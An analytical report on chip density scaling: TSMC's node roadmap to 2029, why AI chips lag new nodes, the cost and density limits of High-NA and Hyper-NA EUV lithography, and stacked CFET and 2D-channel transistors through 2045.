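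Covering more of the area with cells can add little more density. Cells of 0.021 µm² would give 47.6 megabits per mm² if they covered all the area, so at N2 they already cover 80 per cent of it. TSMC expects 48 megabits per mm² at A14, 1.28x as much as N2P, according to IT之家's *台积电公布先进工艺路线图* (2026), a Chinese report on a TSMC forum in Munich. That exceeds the 47.6 maximum, so it requires a smaller cell. Design & Reuse's *TSMC plans A14 production for 2028* cites an unconfirmed target below 0.017 µm², which at 80 per cent coverage would give about 47 megabits per mm², consistent with TSMC's figure. If TSMC achieves that cell size, the cell will have stayed the same size from 2020 to 2028 and then shrunk by about a fifth.

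### What "chip density" means

TSMC publishes two kinds of density figure. Logic density covers logic cells only, while "chip density" describes a mixture of 50 per cent logic, 30 per cent SRAM and 20 per cent analog, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). If these shares refer to area on the older node, the gain in chip density is:

1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ logic gain + 0.3 ÷ SRAM gain + 0.2 ÷ analog gain)

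Logic is about 1.6x as dense at N3E as at N5, while SRAM density is unchanged. If analog circuits became 1.1x as dense, the formula gives 1.26x for the whole chip, close to the 1.3x that TSMC states. If a new node doubled logic density and nothing else shrank, chip density would rise by only a third.

A14 is more balanced, with density gains of 1.23x in logic and 1.28x in SRAM. Given those figures, a 1.2x gain for the whole chip implies that analog density rises by only about 1.04x, though rounding makes the analog figure very uncertain.

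An AI chip may have a different mix of circuits from the one assumed in the published chip density. A design that is mostly logic will gain more density than the published figure, at least on nodes where SRAM shrinks less than logic. WikiChip Fuse warned that some AI start-ups would have trouble sooner than others because their designs devote much of the chip to SRAM.

### The nodes from N7 to A12

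The table gives TSMC's gains from node to node. A dash means that there is no clear published figure.

| Node | Compared with | Logic density | Chip density | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | N7 | 1.8x | – | 2020 |
| N3E | N5 | 1.6x | 1.3x | late 2023 |
| N3P | N3E | – | 1.04x | 2024 |
| N2 | N3E | – | 1.15x | late 2025 |
| A16 | N2P | – | 1.07–1.10x | 2027 |
| N2U | N2P | 1.02–1.03x | – | 2028 |
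| A14 | N2 | 1.23x | 1.2x | 2028 |
| A13 | A14 | 1.06x | – | 2029 |
| A12 | A16 | – | – | 2029 |

A13 is an optical shrink of A14, so TSMC prints the same layout at about 97 per cent of its former width and height. This reduces the area by about 6 per cent (0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.94), which matches TSMC's (2026) figure. A13 appeals to customers largely because they can reuse their A14 designs with little extra work.

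TSMC's A12 node adds backside power to the A14 generation. TSMC has not published A12's density, but Tom's Hardware expects A12 to improve on A16 about as much as A14 improves on N2. None of TSMC's nodes up to 2029 will use High-NA EUV.

A16's date depends on which milestone one counts. Zhang said the process would be ready in 2026 but would enter volume production in 2027, when customers need it. IT之家 puts the start of large-scale production around the end of 2026, with the first chips about a year later.

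Intel and Samsung have published fewer comparable figures. Intel's 18A node already has nanosheets and backside power, and Intel advertises up to 1.3 times the chip density of the previous node, Intel 3. IEEE Spectrum reports that Intel increased SRAM density by up to 23 per cent at 18A, which brought it level with TSMC's N2. Samsung says its 2 nm node, SF2, reduces area by only 5 per cent compared with SF3. Each company chooses its own test circuits, so these figures do not show whose transistors are densest.

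### The same gains per year

The gain from one node to the next is more informative as an annual growth factor, which is the total gain raised to the power of one over the number of years between the nodes. N2 entered volume production in late 2025, and A14 is due in 2028, between two and a quarter and three years later. A gain of 1.2x over that time is 1.2^(1/2.25) = 1.08x a year at best and 1.2^(1/3) = 1.06x at worst. For logic alone, the range is 1.07x to 1.10x.

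The slowdown is persistent. Chip density grew by about 8 per cent a year from N5 to N3E and by 7 per cent a year from N3E to N2. Growth is no faster on the nodes for AI chips. If A12 is 1.2 times as dense as A16, density will rise by 28 to 32 per cent from N2 to A12 over about three and a half years, or 7 to 8 per cent a year.

Multiplying the density gains from each step between N5 in 2020 and A12 in 2029 gives a total gain of 1.9x to 2x. At that pace, density takes nine or ten years to double, compared with the two years Moore described in 1975.

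Finished chips show a similar trend. According to *the pace of progress 4 years later*, the 3 nm nodes made the densest chips about 35 per cent denser than Apple's M1, released in 2020. That is about 6 per cent a year over the five years to the end of 2025.

Dean's historical rate of 1.25x a year is therefore about three times TSMC's recent and planned pace in logarithmic terms. He expects conventional nodes to raise density by an average of 1.1x to 1.2x a year until 2045. The pace in TSMC's published roadmap to 2029 is below that range.

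### Why AI chips lag behind

Nvidia's flagships have usually come out years after the nodes they use. The table counts the years from the first volume production of each node family.

| Chip | Released or due | TSMC process | Family in production since | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | N7 | 2018 | 2 years |
| H100 | 2022 | 4N (N5 family) | 2020 | 2 years |
| GB200 and GB300 (Blackwell) | 2024–2025 | 4NP (N5 family) | 2020 | 4–5 years |
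| Rubin | 2026 | N3 family | late 2022 | nearly 4 years |
| Feynman | 2028 | A16 (reported) | around the end of 2026 | 1–2 years |

Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, is in the same generation as Rubin, so Nvidia appears likely to skip the ordinary N2 node in its flagships. IT之家 reports that Nvidia will be the first customer for A16.

Die size is one reason for the lag. A new process leaves more defects on each wafer, and a large die is more likely to contain one. With 0.2 randomly placed defects per cm², about 82 per cent of 1 cm² phone chips would have no defects, compared with 20 per cent of 8 cm² AI dies. Nvidia can sell some imperfect dies by switching off the faulty parts. Phone makers have also had priority for new processes, and Apple usually gets the earliest capacity.

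TSMC now treats AI chips as a separate market. *TSMC maps dual-track roadmap to 2029 with A12, A13 and N2U* (van Gerven, 2026) describes its plan to release a new node for phones and personal computers every year, and one for AI and high-performance computing every two years. For AI customers, lower power use can matter more than higher density. A16's extra transistors would be less useful if the chip became too hot to run them all, but its power savings more than offset the 7 to 10 per cent increase in density.

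Closing the lag temporarily speeds up density growth in AI chips. From N5 to A16, chip density rises by about 1.6x. If Nvidia makes that move between the GB200 in 2024 and Feynman in 2028, newer nodes will raise its chips' density by about 1.13x a year, compared with TSMC's pace of 1.07x or 1.08x. The true gain will be somewhat smaller, because Blackwell's version of the N5 process is already denser than the original. Once the lag is down to a year or so, AI chips can improve only as fast as new nodes appear.

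Layout changes can also raise a chip's density without a new node, as they probably did between the H100 and the GB300, but such gains depend on how much room for improvement the previous layout left.

Nodes take so long to develop and adopt that the next few years are fairly predictable. TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, said that developing a node such as A14, building the factories and reaching large-scale production now takes five to seven years (TechNews, 2026, *魏哲家曝先進製程進度！A14 於 2028 年量產，A13 與 A12 接棒 2029 年登場*). In November 2026, TSMC released a nearly final A14 design kit, which contains the rules and models that engineers need to design a chip (Shilov, 2026, *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design*). Trial production follows in 2027 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC says A14 process on track for 2028 volume production*).

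Announced nodes therefore largely determine how dense AI chips can be through about 2029. Chips made on A12 will probably appear in 2029 or 2030, and at TSMC's planned pace, its next AI node would not arrive until 2031. Delays could slow density growth, but there is almost no time for an unannounced node to speed it up.

### Stopped, or slower?

Jensen Huang has said for years that Moore's law is over. Nesov, in an exchange with Todd, said that it had mostly stopped for the number of transistors on a die but seemed to continue for price-performance. Dean disagreed and said that density growth had slowed by at most a factor of two.

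The argument that scaling has stopped is strongest for SRAM, whose cells have been the same size since 2020, and for cost. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) concludes that the cost and energy advantages of scaling "have nearly stopped", because manufacturing costs more per unit of area and the energy used by on-chip memory is falling more slowly. But the cost argument is about the price of transistors, and their density is still rising. TSMC's plans for A14 also suggest that SRAM cells can still shrink somewhat.

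"Slowed by half" describes density growth in AI chips better than in nodes. Half of Dean's 1.25x a year, on a log scale, is about 1.12x a year. Density on Nvidia's chips rose 1.10x a year between the H100 and GB300, and their nodes may raise it slightly faster until Feynman. On the same scale, density growth across nodes has slowed to about a third of Dean's rate, and to about a fifth of the rate needed to double every two years.

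The slow start makes Dean's long-run range harder to reach. If density grows by 1.07x a year from 2025 to 2029, it has to grow by 1.11x a year from then until 2045 to average 1.1x over the twenty years. An average of 1.2x would require 1.23x a year after 2029. AI chips can gain a little by adopting nodes sooner, but cutting the lag by three years would add only about one percentage point a year over two decades. So even the bottom of Dean's range probably requires density growth to speed up again in the 2030s.

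## High-NA EUV: what it adds and what it costs

All the density gains TSMC has announced up to 2029 rely on a type of lithography machine it already uses. From 2030 it plans to add High-NA EUV machines, which print finer lines in a single exposure. Their optics could in principle raise density 2.8-fold. But chipmakers can already print very fine lines by exposing the same layer several times, so much of the benefit will probably be lower cost rather than higher density.

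### How finely light can print

A lithography machine, or scanner, projects a shrunken image of a mask, a plate that carries the design of one chip layer. The image falls on a wafer coated with photoresist, a film that changes chemically where light hits it. After developing the film, the factory etches the pattern into the material underneath. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Glass and air absorb this light, so EUV scanners use mirrors instead of lenses and work in a vacuum. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

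The Rayleigh formula gives the smallest feature that a scanner can print in one exposure:

feature size = k1 × wavelength ÷ NA

Feature size here means half the pitch, or the width of one line in a pattern of equal lines and gaps. NA is the numerical aperture, or how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. Fine patterns on the mask scatter light at wide angles, and the image loses detail if that light misses the mirrors. k1 covers everything else, including the illumination, the mask and the resist. *High NA EUV lithography*, from the Belgian chip research institute imec, puts the physical limit of k1 at 0.25.

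The EUV scanners in general use have an NA of 0.33, and the industry now calls them Low-NA. High-NA scanners have an NA of 0.55. With a k1 of 0.32, the formula gives feature sizes of 0.32 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 13 nm for Low-NA and 0.32 × 13.5 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 8 nm for High-NA. These sizes match ASML's published figures and correspond to lines 26 nm and 16 nm apart, measured centre to centre. At the limit of k1, the feature sizes would be about 10 nm and 6 nm.

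The formula describes the optical image, but the resist chemistry usually resolves less detail. In 2024, imec printed lines 16 nm apart in resist with one High-NA exposure. A year later, it had made metal lines 20 nm apart by a method suited to industrial wiring and ruthenium lines 18 nm apart by another method.

A higher NA also sharpens the contrast between light and dark. When imec printed holes and pillars 29 nm apart on both kinds of scanner, those made with High-NA varied 18 to 42 per cent less in size.

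The drawback is a shallower depth of focus, the range of heights over which the image stays sharp. Depth of focus is inversely proportional to the square of the NA, so High-NA has 36 per cent of the depth of Low-NA. The wafer must therefore be extremely flat and the resist very thin. Nenni (2026), in *ASML High-NA EUV is Not Ready for High-Volume Production*, says that thin resist absorbs less light, which makes random defects such as broken lines and missing holes more likely.

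### Half the exposure field

Making the optics larger created a problem at the mask, because an EUV mask is a mirror and reflects fine patterns poorly when light arrives at steep angles. Patel, Koch and Graphein (2023) explain in *ASML Dilemma* that ASML had to choose between a larger mask and a smaller exposure field, the area of wafer that one exposure covers. Chipmakers preferred the smaller field because the equipment that makes, inspects and handles masks is built for 6-inch square masks.

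The optics are therefore anamorphic, meaning they shrink the image by different amounts in the two directions. *OPC and modeling solution to support 0.55NA EUV stitching* (2024) gives the factors as 4 and 8. A 104 × 132 mm mask pattern shrunk by 4 in both directions covers 26 × 33 mm of wafer, or 858 mm². Shrinking the longer side by 8 instead reduces this to 26 × 16.5 mm, or 429 mm².

Phone and laptop chips fit easily into the smaller field, but the largest AI dies do not. The H100's die covers 814 mm², and each of the two dies in a Blackwell GPU is about as large. A designer can either divide such a chip into smaller dies and join them in the package, or use stitching, in which the scanner prints the two halves of a die in separate exposures and lines them up so that the circuits meet.

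Intel found that its High-NA scanner could align a layer to within 0.6 nm of one printed on a Low-NA scanner. Intel and ASML took this as evidence that stitching carries no penalty. Patel and Koch (2025), in *High-NA is Here (for R&D), EUV Cost, Pattern Shaping Gaining Share*, were less sure that companies without their own factories would accept stitched dies. They expected at least some restrictions on what designers could place near the seam.

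Those restrictions may add very little area. Semiconductor Engineering's *Are Larger Reticle Sizes On The Horizon?* describes design methods that keep blocks of logic on one side of the seam and group related connections together. These methods reduced the area penalty to less than 0.5 per cent and the performance loss to about 0.2 per cent, although any features that still cross the seam are hard to print.

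Lost time is a bigger drawback. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, ASML's current High-NA model, the EXE:5200B, processes 175 wafers an hour without stitching and 135 with it. A factory making large AI dies would lose almost a quarter of the scanner's output on the stitched layers.

### Why finer features need more light

The dose is the light energy that reaches each unit of wafer area. ASML quotes the EXE:5200B's speed at a dose of 50 millijoules per cm². At that dose, about 34 photons land on each square nanometre, so a square 13 nm on a side receives about 5,700 photons and one 8 nm on a side about 2,200.

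Photons arrive at random, so the number landing on a square varies by roughly the square root of the average, which is 1.3 per cent for the larger square and 2.1 per cent for the smaller one. The smaller square would need 2.6 times the dose to have the same relative variation as the larger one. The real variation is larger for both because the resist absorbs only some of the light.

A scanner can deliver a higher dose with a brighter light source or by spending longer on each field. Spending longer reduces the number of wafers processed per hour and raises the cost of each one. Patel and colleagues argued in 2023 that ASML's light sources were improving too slowly to keep up with the doses that finer features need.

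The main technical argument for multi-patterning, which prints a layer in two or more exposures, is that each exposure can be faster. In double patterning, each exposure prints every other line, so its features are about twice as far apart as the final ones. Each exposure then needs a much lower dose, and the scanner can run as fast as its moving parts allow. Patel and colleagues estimated that two fast Low-NA exposures would cost less than one slow High-NA exposure until about 2030.

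High-NA can still need less light for the same pattern. For its holes and pillars 29 nm apart, imec measured a roughly 60 per cent improvement in the required dose. But imec compared single exposures of one pattern on two scanners, whereas a chipmaker usually has to compare one fine exposure with several coarser ones.

### What one exposure costs

An EXE:5200B High-NA scanner costs about $380 million, and other estimates for High-NA scanners go up to $400 million. A current Low-NA scanner costs roughly $180 million to $200 million. IBM, which develops chip processes but does not mass-produce chips, presented a cost comparison at a lithography conference in February 2025. Patel and Koch report that, in IBM's data, one High-NA exposure costs about 2.5 times as much as a Low-NA one.

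At that ratio, replacing two Low-NA exposures with one High-NA exposure raises the cost by 25 per cent. Replacing three saves 17 per cent and replacing four saves 38 per cent. A single High-NA exposure also avoids the deposition and etching steps that multi-patterning needs between exposures, which saves more. IBM estimated that a four-mask Low-NA process costs 1.7 to 2.1 times as much as a single High-NA pass, compared with 1.6 times when only the exposures are counted.

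*Affordable EUV Lithography Supporting Logic and DRAM Roadmaps into the Next Decade* (Storms, 2025), by ASML's head of High-NA product management, puts the saving on critical layers at 20 to 35 per cent. That is about what IBM's ratio implies for layers that need three or four exposures.

The main disagreement is over how many layers need that many exposures. Patel and Koch found that High-NA had a cost advantage for only about three of the roughly 100 layers in Intel's 14A process. They noted that TSMC's A14 might not use triple exposures at all. *TSMC skips high-NA for A14* (van Gerven, 2025) quotes TSMC's Kevin Zhang as saying the company could move from 2 nm to A14 without High-NA while keeping the number of processing steps similar.

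Scanner price and speed explain most of IBM's ratio. A High-NA scanner costs about 2.1 times as much as a Low-NA one and handles 175 wafers an hour instead of 220, so the scanner cost per exposure is 2.1 × 220 ÷ 175 ≈ 2.7 times as high. The table repeats this calculation for the models on ASML's roadmap, as Tom's Hardware lists them. It assumes the price ratio stays at 2.1 and leaves out costs such as masks and resist.

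| Years | Low-NA wafers per hour | High-NA, unstitched | High-NA, stitched | Cost ratio, unstitched | Cost ratio, stitched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–2026 | 220 | 175 | 135 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 2027–2028 | 260 | 190 | 160 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| 2029–2031 | 300 | 195 | 175 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 2032–2033 | 330 | 210 | 180 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

On this rough estimate, one stitched exposure costs more than three Low-NA exposures. High-NA would therefore have to replace four exposures to save scanner time on a large AI die, unless savings on other steps made up the difference. Designers can avoid this problem by splitting the chip into dies that fit the smaller field.

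The comparison also gets worse for High-NA over time, because ASML expects to speed up Low-NA scanners more. Low-NA models can use the faster wafer stages developed for High-NA, and ASML has demonstrated a brighter, 1,000-watt light source. TrendForce's *Behind TSMC's High-NA EUV Deferral* (2026) reports that ASML expects Low-NA to remain the main technology in EUV manufacturing for many years.

### What fewer steps are worth

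Intel justifies High-NA by savings across the whole process, not just in exposure. For one metal layer, Intel replaced three Low-NA exposures and more than 40 process steps with a single High-NA exposure and far fewer steps. Each step takes time and can introduce a defect, so a shorter process can raise yield, the share of dies that work, and finish wafers sooner. High-NA also frees Low-NA scanners for other layers, which is very valuable when a factory is short of them.

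The strongest evidence so far is ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (15 July 2026), which reported that Intel was shipping some of its Panther Lake laptop processors with layers printed on High-NA scanners. Intel has qualified those layers on both Low-NA and High-NA scanners, with matching yields. The chips are made on Intel's 18A node, which was designed for Low-NA and does not need High-NA scanners.

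More Than Moore's *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* interprets this as practice for later nodes. If something goes wrong with a High-NA layer, Intel can print it on the older scanners and still ship. The matched yields are evidence against the claim that High-NA cannot work in mass production. They are weaker evidence about AI chips, because the dies in a laptop processor are small enough not to need stitching, and Intel has not published its cost per wafer.

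In a September update, ASML (2026) said that Intel had processed more than a million wafers on High-NA scanners, up from 30,000 in early 2025. The total includes wafers used for tool testing and research as well as products, so it cannot be used to work out how many laptop chips the scanners have helped to make.

High-NA could also give designers more freedom. To make multi-patterning easier, designers have for years drawn the lines on each critical layer in only one direction, so a wire that needs to turn a corner has to go through another layer. imec has used High-NA to print layers with wires in both directions, and to print curved shapes. imec says curved designs can reduce the area of standard cells by 20 per cent while leaving more space between the wires of the lowest metal layer. That would raise density 1.25-fold, though only in circuits that designers redraw this way.

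### From research to volume production

| Company | Product | Use in volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | Laptop processors (some layers) | Since 2026 |
| Samsung | DRAM | By 2028 |
| SK hynix | DRAM | Target of 2028 |
| TSMC | Advanced logic | From 2030 |

The memory chips in an HBM stack are DRAM. *中은 EUV도 막혔는데…삼성·TSMC·인텔, ASML과 '초격차'* (박 and 황, 2026) reports the plans of both Korean memory makers. High-NA may suit DRAM better than AI processors, because DRAM dies are small enough to avoid stitching. For one difficult DRAM layer, imec found that one High-NA mask could replace at least three Low-NA masks.

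Samsung is more cautious about High-NA in its foundry business. *Samsung keeps High-NA EUV rollout cautious as foundry profitability remains the focus* (Chen, 2026) says the debate there is now more about financial returns than yield. Intel plans to offer High-NA at 14A as an option alongside a Low-NA version.

TSMC makes nearly all AI chips, so its position on High-NA matters most for them. In April 2026, Zhang said that TSMC had no plans to use High-NA in production through 2029 and called the machines "very, very expensive" (King and Wu, *TSMC says ASML's latest chipmaking gear is too pricey to use*). In September, ASML and TSMC jointly announced that TSMC intends to use High-NA in volume production from 2030 (ASML, 2026).

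The two statements are consistent because the first covered only the years to 2029. In September, TSMC added a date and said it expects to use more High-NA layers as transistor designs become more complex. It did not name the first node that will use High-NA, but Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030* gives A10 or A11 as the most likely.

Nenni wrote in May that High-NA was not ready for logic production and might never be, at least in its original form. Intel's shipments and TSMC's date have since made the first claim out of date and weakened the second. His economic objection has held up better, since TSMC's A14, A13 and A12 nodes do not use High-NA.

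TSMC and ASML also want to replace the 6-inch mask with a 6 × 12-inch one, which would restore the full 858 mm² field, so that large dies would no longer need stitching. The companies aim to have a pilot line for the masks by 2031 and High-NA scanners ready to use them in production by 2033. Samsung has joined the effort. *TSMC, ASML's 2031 photomask target* (Huang, November 2026) gives the same schedule.

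ASML expects the larger masks to make High-NA scanners up to 40 per cent more productive. A 40 per cent gain would reduce the ratio from 3.3 to about 2.4 at the unstitched speed in the last row of the cost table, and from 3.9 to about 2.8 at the stitched speed. High-NA would then again be economical for layers that need three exposures, even on large AI dies. The actual ratio would be somewhat higher, because a scanner that handles larger masks will probably cost more.

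The schedule could easily slip. Mask makers have used the 6-inch format since the 1980s, and changing it means replacing the equipment that makes, coats, inspects, cleans and carries masks. Patel and Koch compare the task to moving to larger wafers. The industry last tried that with the move from 300 to 450 mm, which failed. They also note that ASML has a financial reason to hesitate, since a customer with more productive scanners needs fewer of them.

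### An upper bound on density

At the same k1, High-NA prints features 0.33 ÷ 0.55 = 0.6 times as large as Low-NA. If every feature shrank by that much in both directions, a circuit would take up 0.36 times the area, so density would rise by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 2.8. Spread evenly over the 15 years from 2030 to 2045, that gain is 1.07x a year.

Equipment makers and their customers often quote a slightly higher figure. Evertiq's *SK hynix introduces 'industry's first' commercial High NA EUV* (2025) gives a 2.9-fold increase in density from features 1.7 times smaller. The difference comes from rounding 1.67 up to 1.7 before squaring.

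The bound is generous because it starts from the finest lines that Low-NA can print in one exposure, which are 26 nm apart. Chipmakers already print lines closer together than this by using multi-patterning. More Than Moore, drawing on imec's roadmap, puts the tightest wires at about 21 nm apart for nodes such as N2. Reducing that spacing to High-NA's single-exposure limit of 16 nm would raise density only 1.7-fold, even if everything else on the chip shrank in proportion.

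High-NA EUV probably won't bring features other than the wires closer together. Gates are still roughly 50 nm apart, and a Low-NA scanner can already print them in a single exposure. The main obstacle to moving them closer is leakage, which sharper optics do not reduce. If only the wires move closer together, cells become shorter but no narrower.

| What High-NA changes | Density gain | Annual growth, 2030–2045 |
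|---|---|---|
| All features shrink from the Low-NA to the High-NA limit | 2.8x | 7% |
| Wires go from 21 to 16 nm apart, and gates shrink in proportion | 1.7x | 4% |
| Wires go from 21 to 16 nm apart, gates stay the same | 1.3x | 2% |
| Wires go from 21 to 18 nm apart, gates stay the same | 1.2x | 1% |

The last row uses the most closely spaced metal lines that imec has made with one High-NA exposure. These estimates cover only the direct effect of finer single exposures. Chipmakers could also use High-NA double patterning to print lines less than 16 nm apart, but they would then pay for two expensive exposures.

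According to imec, Low-NA EUV can print lines 20 nm apart with multi-patterning, but the most critical metal layers would then need three or four masks instead of one. For those layers, High-NA would lower the cost of a given density without increasing density.

Cheaper printing can still affect how far density rises. As lines get closer together, Low-NA needs more exposures per layer, and each must align almost perfectly with the others. TrendForce cites an expectation that this will become too difficult at nodes of around 1 nm and below. A company that could not afford five or six exposures per layer might stop shrinking its wires, but High-NA could let it continue. High-NA would then account for more of the later density gains than the last rows of the table suggest.

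### Hyper-NA

ASML is also studying a successor called Hyper-NA, with an NA of about 0.75. At a k1 of 0.32, it would print 5.8 nm features, or lines a little under 12 nm apart. This could raise density by at most another factor of (0.75 ÷ 0.55)² ≈ 1.9. The maximum gain from Low-NA to Hyper-NA would then be 5.2x, or about 12 per cent a year if the industry had fully adopted Hyper-NA by 2045. The real gain would be smaller, for the same reasons as with High-NA.

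ASML put Hyper-NA on its roadmap in 2024 but has not committed to building it. Chief executive Christophe Fouquet said the company had the technology "in our back pocket" for when customers need it and the business case makes sense (van Gerven, 2025, *ASML teases detail of hyper-NA EUV optics*). At a 2026 conference, ASML's Jos Benschop said the next step would probably be needed by the second half of the 2030s (Malik, *The Future Of EUV*).

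A further increase in numerical aperture would reduce depth of focus to about 54 per cent of High-NA's, which calls for even thinner resist. At the wider angles, light in one of its two polarisations reduces image contrast, and filtering it out wastes light. Electrons that the light releases in the resist also blur the pattern by about 2 nm, which better optics cannot correct. The optics themselves seem manageable, because ASML can limit their size by moving the last mirror closer to the wafer.

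As with High-NA, cost may decide whether chipmakers adopt Hyper-NA. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate of about $720 million per Hyper-NA scanner, nearly twice the price of a High-NA scanner. Hyper-NA would have to compete with High-NA double patterning, just as High-NA now competes with Low-NA double patterning.

Hyper-NA would also have to compete with improvements in k1. IBM Research's *IBM demonstrates High NA EUV process capability* describes work on controlling the polarisation of light so that both existing kinds of scanner can print finer features. Lowering k1 from 0.32 to 0.28 would reduce High-NA's feature size from 7.9 to 6.9 nm. At the physical limit of 0.25, which no factory is likely to reach, it would be 6.1 nm, close to what Hyper-NA would print at today's k1.

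Hyper-NA may arrive too late to matter much by 2045. ASML shipped the first High-NA scanner in December 2023, and TSMC plans to use High-NA in volume production from 2030, more than six years later. If the first Hyper-NA scanner shipped in 2036 and TSMC took equally long to adopt it, volume production would begin around 2042.

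## How far density can rise by 2045

Sharper optics alone can raise density only modestly, so chipmakers plan to stack transistors on top of one another. Under imec's latest roadmap, logic would become about 3.2 times as dense by 2038, or roughly 10% denser each year. Whole chips would gain less, because memory and analog circuits shrink more slowly. Physics allows far greater density, but heat, the cost of stacking and research budgets are likely to stop chipmakers before they reach the physical limit.

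### From nanosheets to stacked transistors

Logic circuits combine n-type transistors, which conduct when the voltage on their gate is high, with p-type transistors, which conduct when it is low. In today's cells the two kinds sit side by side, and the gap between them limits how short a cell can be. According to *A Tale of Two Sides of Wafer* (2025), nanosheet cells with this layout cannot get much shorter than five wires. A complementary FET (CFET) stacks one kind on top of the other, which removes the gap and allows cells four or even three wires tall.

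imec expects nanosheets to last until its A10 node. At that point they would take the form of a "forksheet", in which an insulating wall lets neighbouring transistors sit closer together, as imec's *The near-term logic technology roadmap* explains. CFETs would take over at A7. The table uses the gate pitches and cell heights in Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. Multiplying the two gives the area of a cell one gate wide, and the density columns compare that area between nodes.

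| Node | Expected | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Logic density (N2 = 1) | Gain over previous node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | In production | 48 | 132 | 1 | – |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 1.22 | 1.22x |
| A10 | 2030–2031 | 42 | 98 | 1.54 | 1.26x |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 1.89 | 1.23x |
| A5 | 2035–2036 | 42 | 64 | 2.36 | 1.25x |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3.25 | 1.38x |

The A14 row is close to TSMC's figure of 1.23x for logic. Most of the later gains come from shorter cells, since the gate pitch falls by less than a fifth over the whole period. The last step is the largest and least certain, and Tom's Hardware notes that it might need Hyper-NA EUV.

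Logic density growth of 1.10x a year is at the bottom of the 1.1x to 1.2x range that Dean expects for density until 2045. The density of whole chips would grow more slowly. If SRAM became twice as dense by 2038 and analog circuits 1.1 times as dense, a chip with TSMC's standard mix of circuits would have 2.1 times as many transistors per mm². That is growth of 1.06x a year, slightly below the current pace.

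Roadmaps have also tended to slip. In 2024, SemiWiki expected CFETs around 2029. *How to Identify Suitable Gate Dielectrics for Transistors based on Two-Dimensional Semiconductors* (2025) includes a table of requirements from the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), which has CFETs in production by 2031. imec now says 2033, and Wccftech describes a version of imec's roadmap with A7 in 2034 and A3 in 2040. If A3 arrives in 2040, logic density would grow about 1.085x a year.

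Engineers have also been too pessimistic. IRDS (2016) projected that pitches would stop shrinking around 2024, and the 2022 edition moved this to 2028. Forecasters have therefore predicted both the end of conventional shrinking and the arrival of its replacement too early.

### What laboratories have built

CFETs work in small test circuits. At a conference in December 2025, TSMC presented the first 101-stage ring oscillator made from CFETs, according to EMSNow's *The 2025 IEEE International Electron Devices Meeting To Showcase Latest Technologies* (2025). A ring oscillator is a loop of simple circuits that engineers use to measure speed. A TSMC CFET oscillator has around 1,000 transistors, according to TrendForce, while Nvidia's GB300 has 208 billion.

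The test devices are already close to the size that production would require. Intel has made CFET circuits with gates 45 nm apart and power connections on the back of the wafer, and Samsung has reached 42 nm (VLSI Symposium's *2026 IEEE SYMPOSIUM ON VLSI TECHNOLOGY IMAGES AND CAPTIONS* (2026)). Samsung's spacing matches the gate pitch imec specifies for A7. The history of nanosheets gives a rough idea of when CFETs could reach production. Researchers presented stacked nanosheet transistors in 2017, and TSMC began volume production eight years later. The same delay after the 2025 results would put CFETs in production in 2033.

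Chipmakers want to use a new transistor for several nodes, so CFET cells will have to keep shrinking after they are introduced. As the cells get shorter, the sheets inside them get narrower and carry less current. imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* (2026) describes simulations of what it would take to maintain speed. A7 needs gates with less stray capacitance, and A5 needs forksheet walls as well. A3 also needs the silicon crystal to face one way for n-type transistors and another for p-type ones, which raises the current by up to 20 per cent. imec has made working transistors with the two orientations by bonding two wafers before building the devices.

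Estimates of the density gain from CFETs vary. According to *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026), Intel says its CFET experiments shrank logic by 30 to 50 per cent. That would make the logic 1.4 to 2 times as dense. imec's roadmap has density rising only 1.23x from A10 to A7, probably because forksheets will already have delivered part of the gain.

The most relevant test for AI chips is a simulation in *System-Technology Co-Evaluation of A7 CFET and A10 NSFET Technologies from Cell Parasitics* (Benkhelifa, Mayr and colleagues, 2026). It compared a small AI accelerator, a grid of 32 × 32 multiplying units, laid out with nanosheets at A10 and with CFETs at A7. The CFET version took up 24.7 per cent less area, so it was 1.33 times as dense. Its individual cells were about 6 per cent slower, because the connections between stacked transistors add resistance and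 capacitance. But the smaller layout needed 12 per cent less wire, and the finished design ran 30 per cent faster at the same voltage. Part of the gain came from the tighter pitches and better insulators assumed for A7.

Stacking more than two tiers of transistors brings much less benefit. Jin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Myth of Four-Tier Stacked Transistors for Logic*, compared a small processor core built from four tiers with one built from two. The four-tier core's cell height per transistor pair was 40 per cent lower, which should have made the core 1.67 times as dense. But its area was only 12.8 per cent smaller, making it 1.15 times as dense, and it ran 10.9 per cent slower at equal power.

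Connections to the buried transistors took up much of the space that stacking saved. Many cells also have an odd number of transistor pairs, which leaves part of a four-transistor column unused. Jin and colleagues estimated that fitting such cells together like Tetris pieces would recover only about 3 per cent of the area. Offsetting the upper and lower transistors solved the speed problem in a test circuit but made manufacturing much more complicated.

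### Channels a few atoms thick

Two-dimensional semiconductors may eventually replace silicon in the channel. They are sheets one or a few atoms thick, so a gate can control them more tightly than it can silicon. In principle, this allows a shorter gate without too much leakage, and therefore a smaller gate pitch. imec has made n-type and p-type transistors from them at a 50 nm pitch, using a factory process for 300 mm wafers.

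Complete circuits are still at an early stage. *Chips in the Flatland* (2026), a review of the field, describes three microprocessors so far. The first, in 2017, had 115 transistors. Doubling every two years would have brought this to 1,840 by 2025, and the two newer processors exceed that. They are comparable to Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, which had about 2,300 transistors. Blackwell has nearly 100 million times as many transistors as the 4004.

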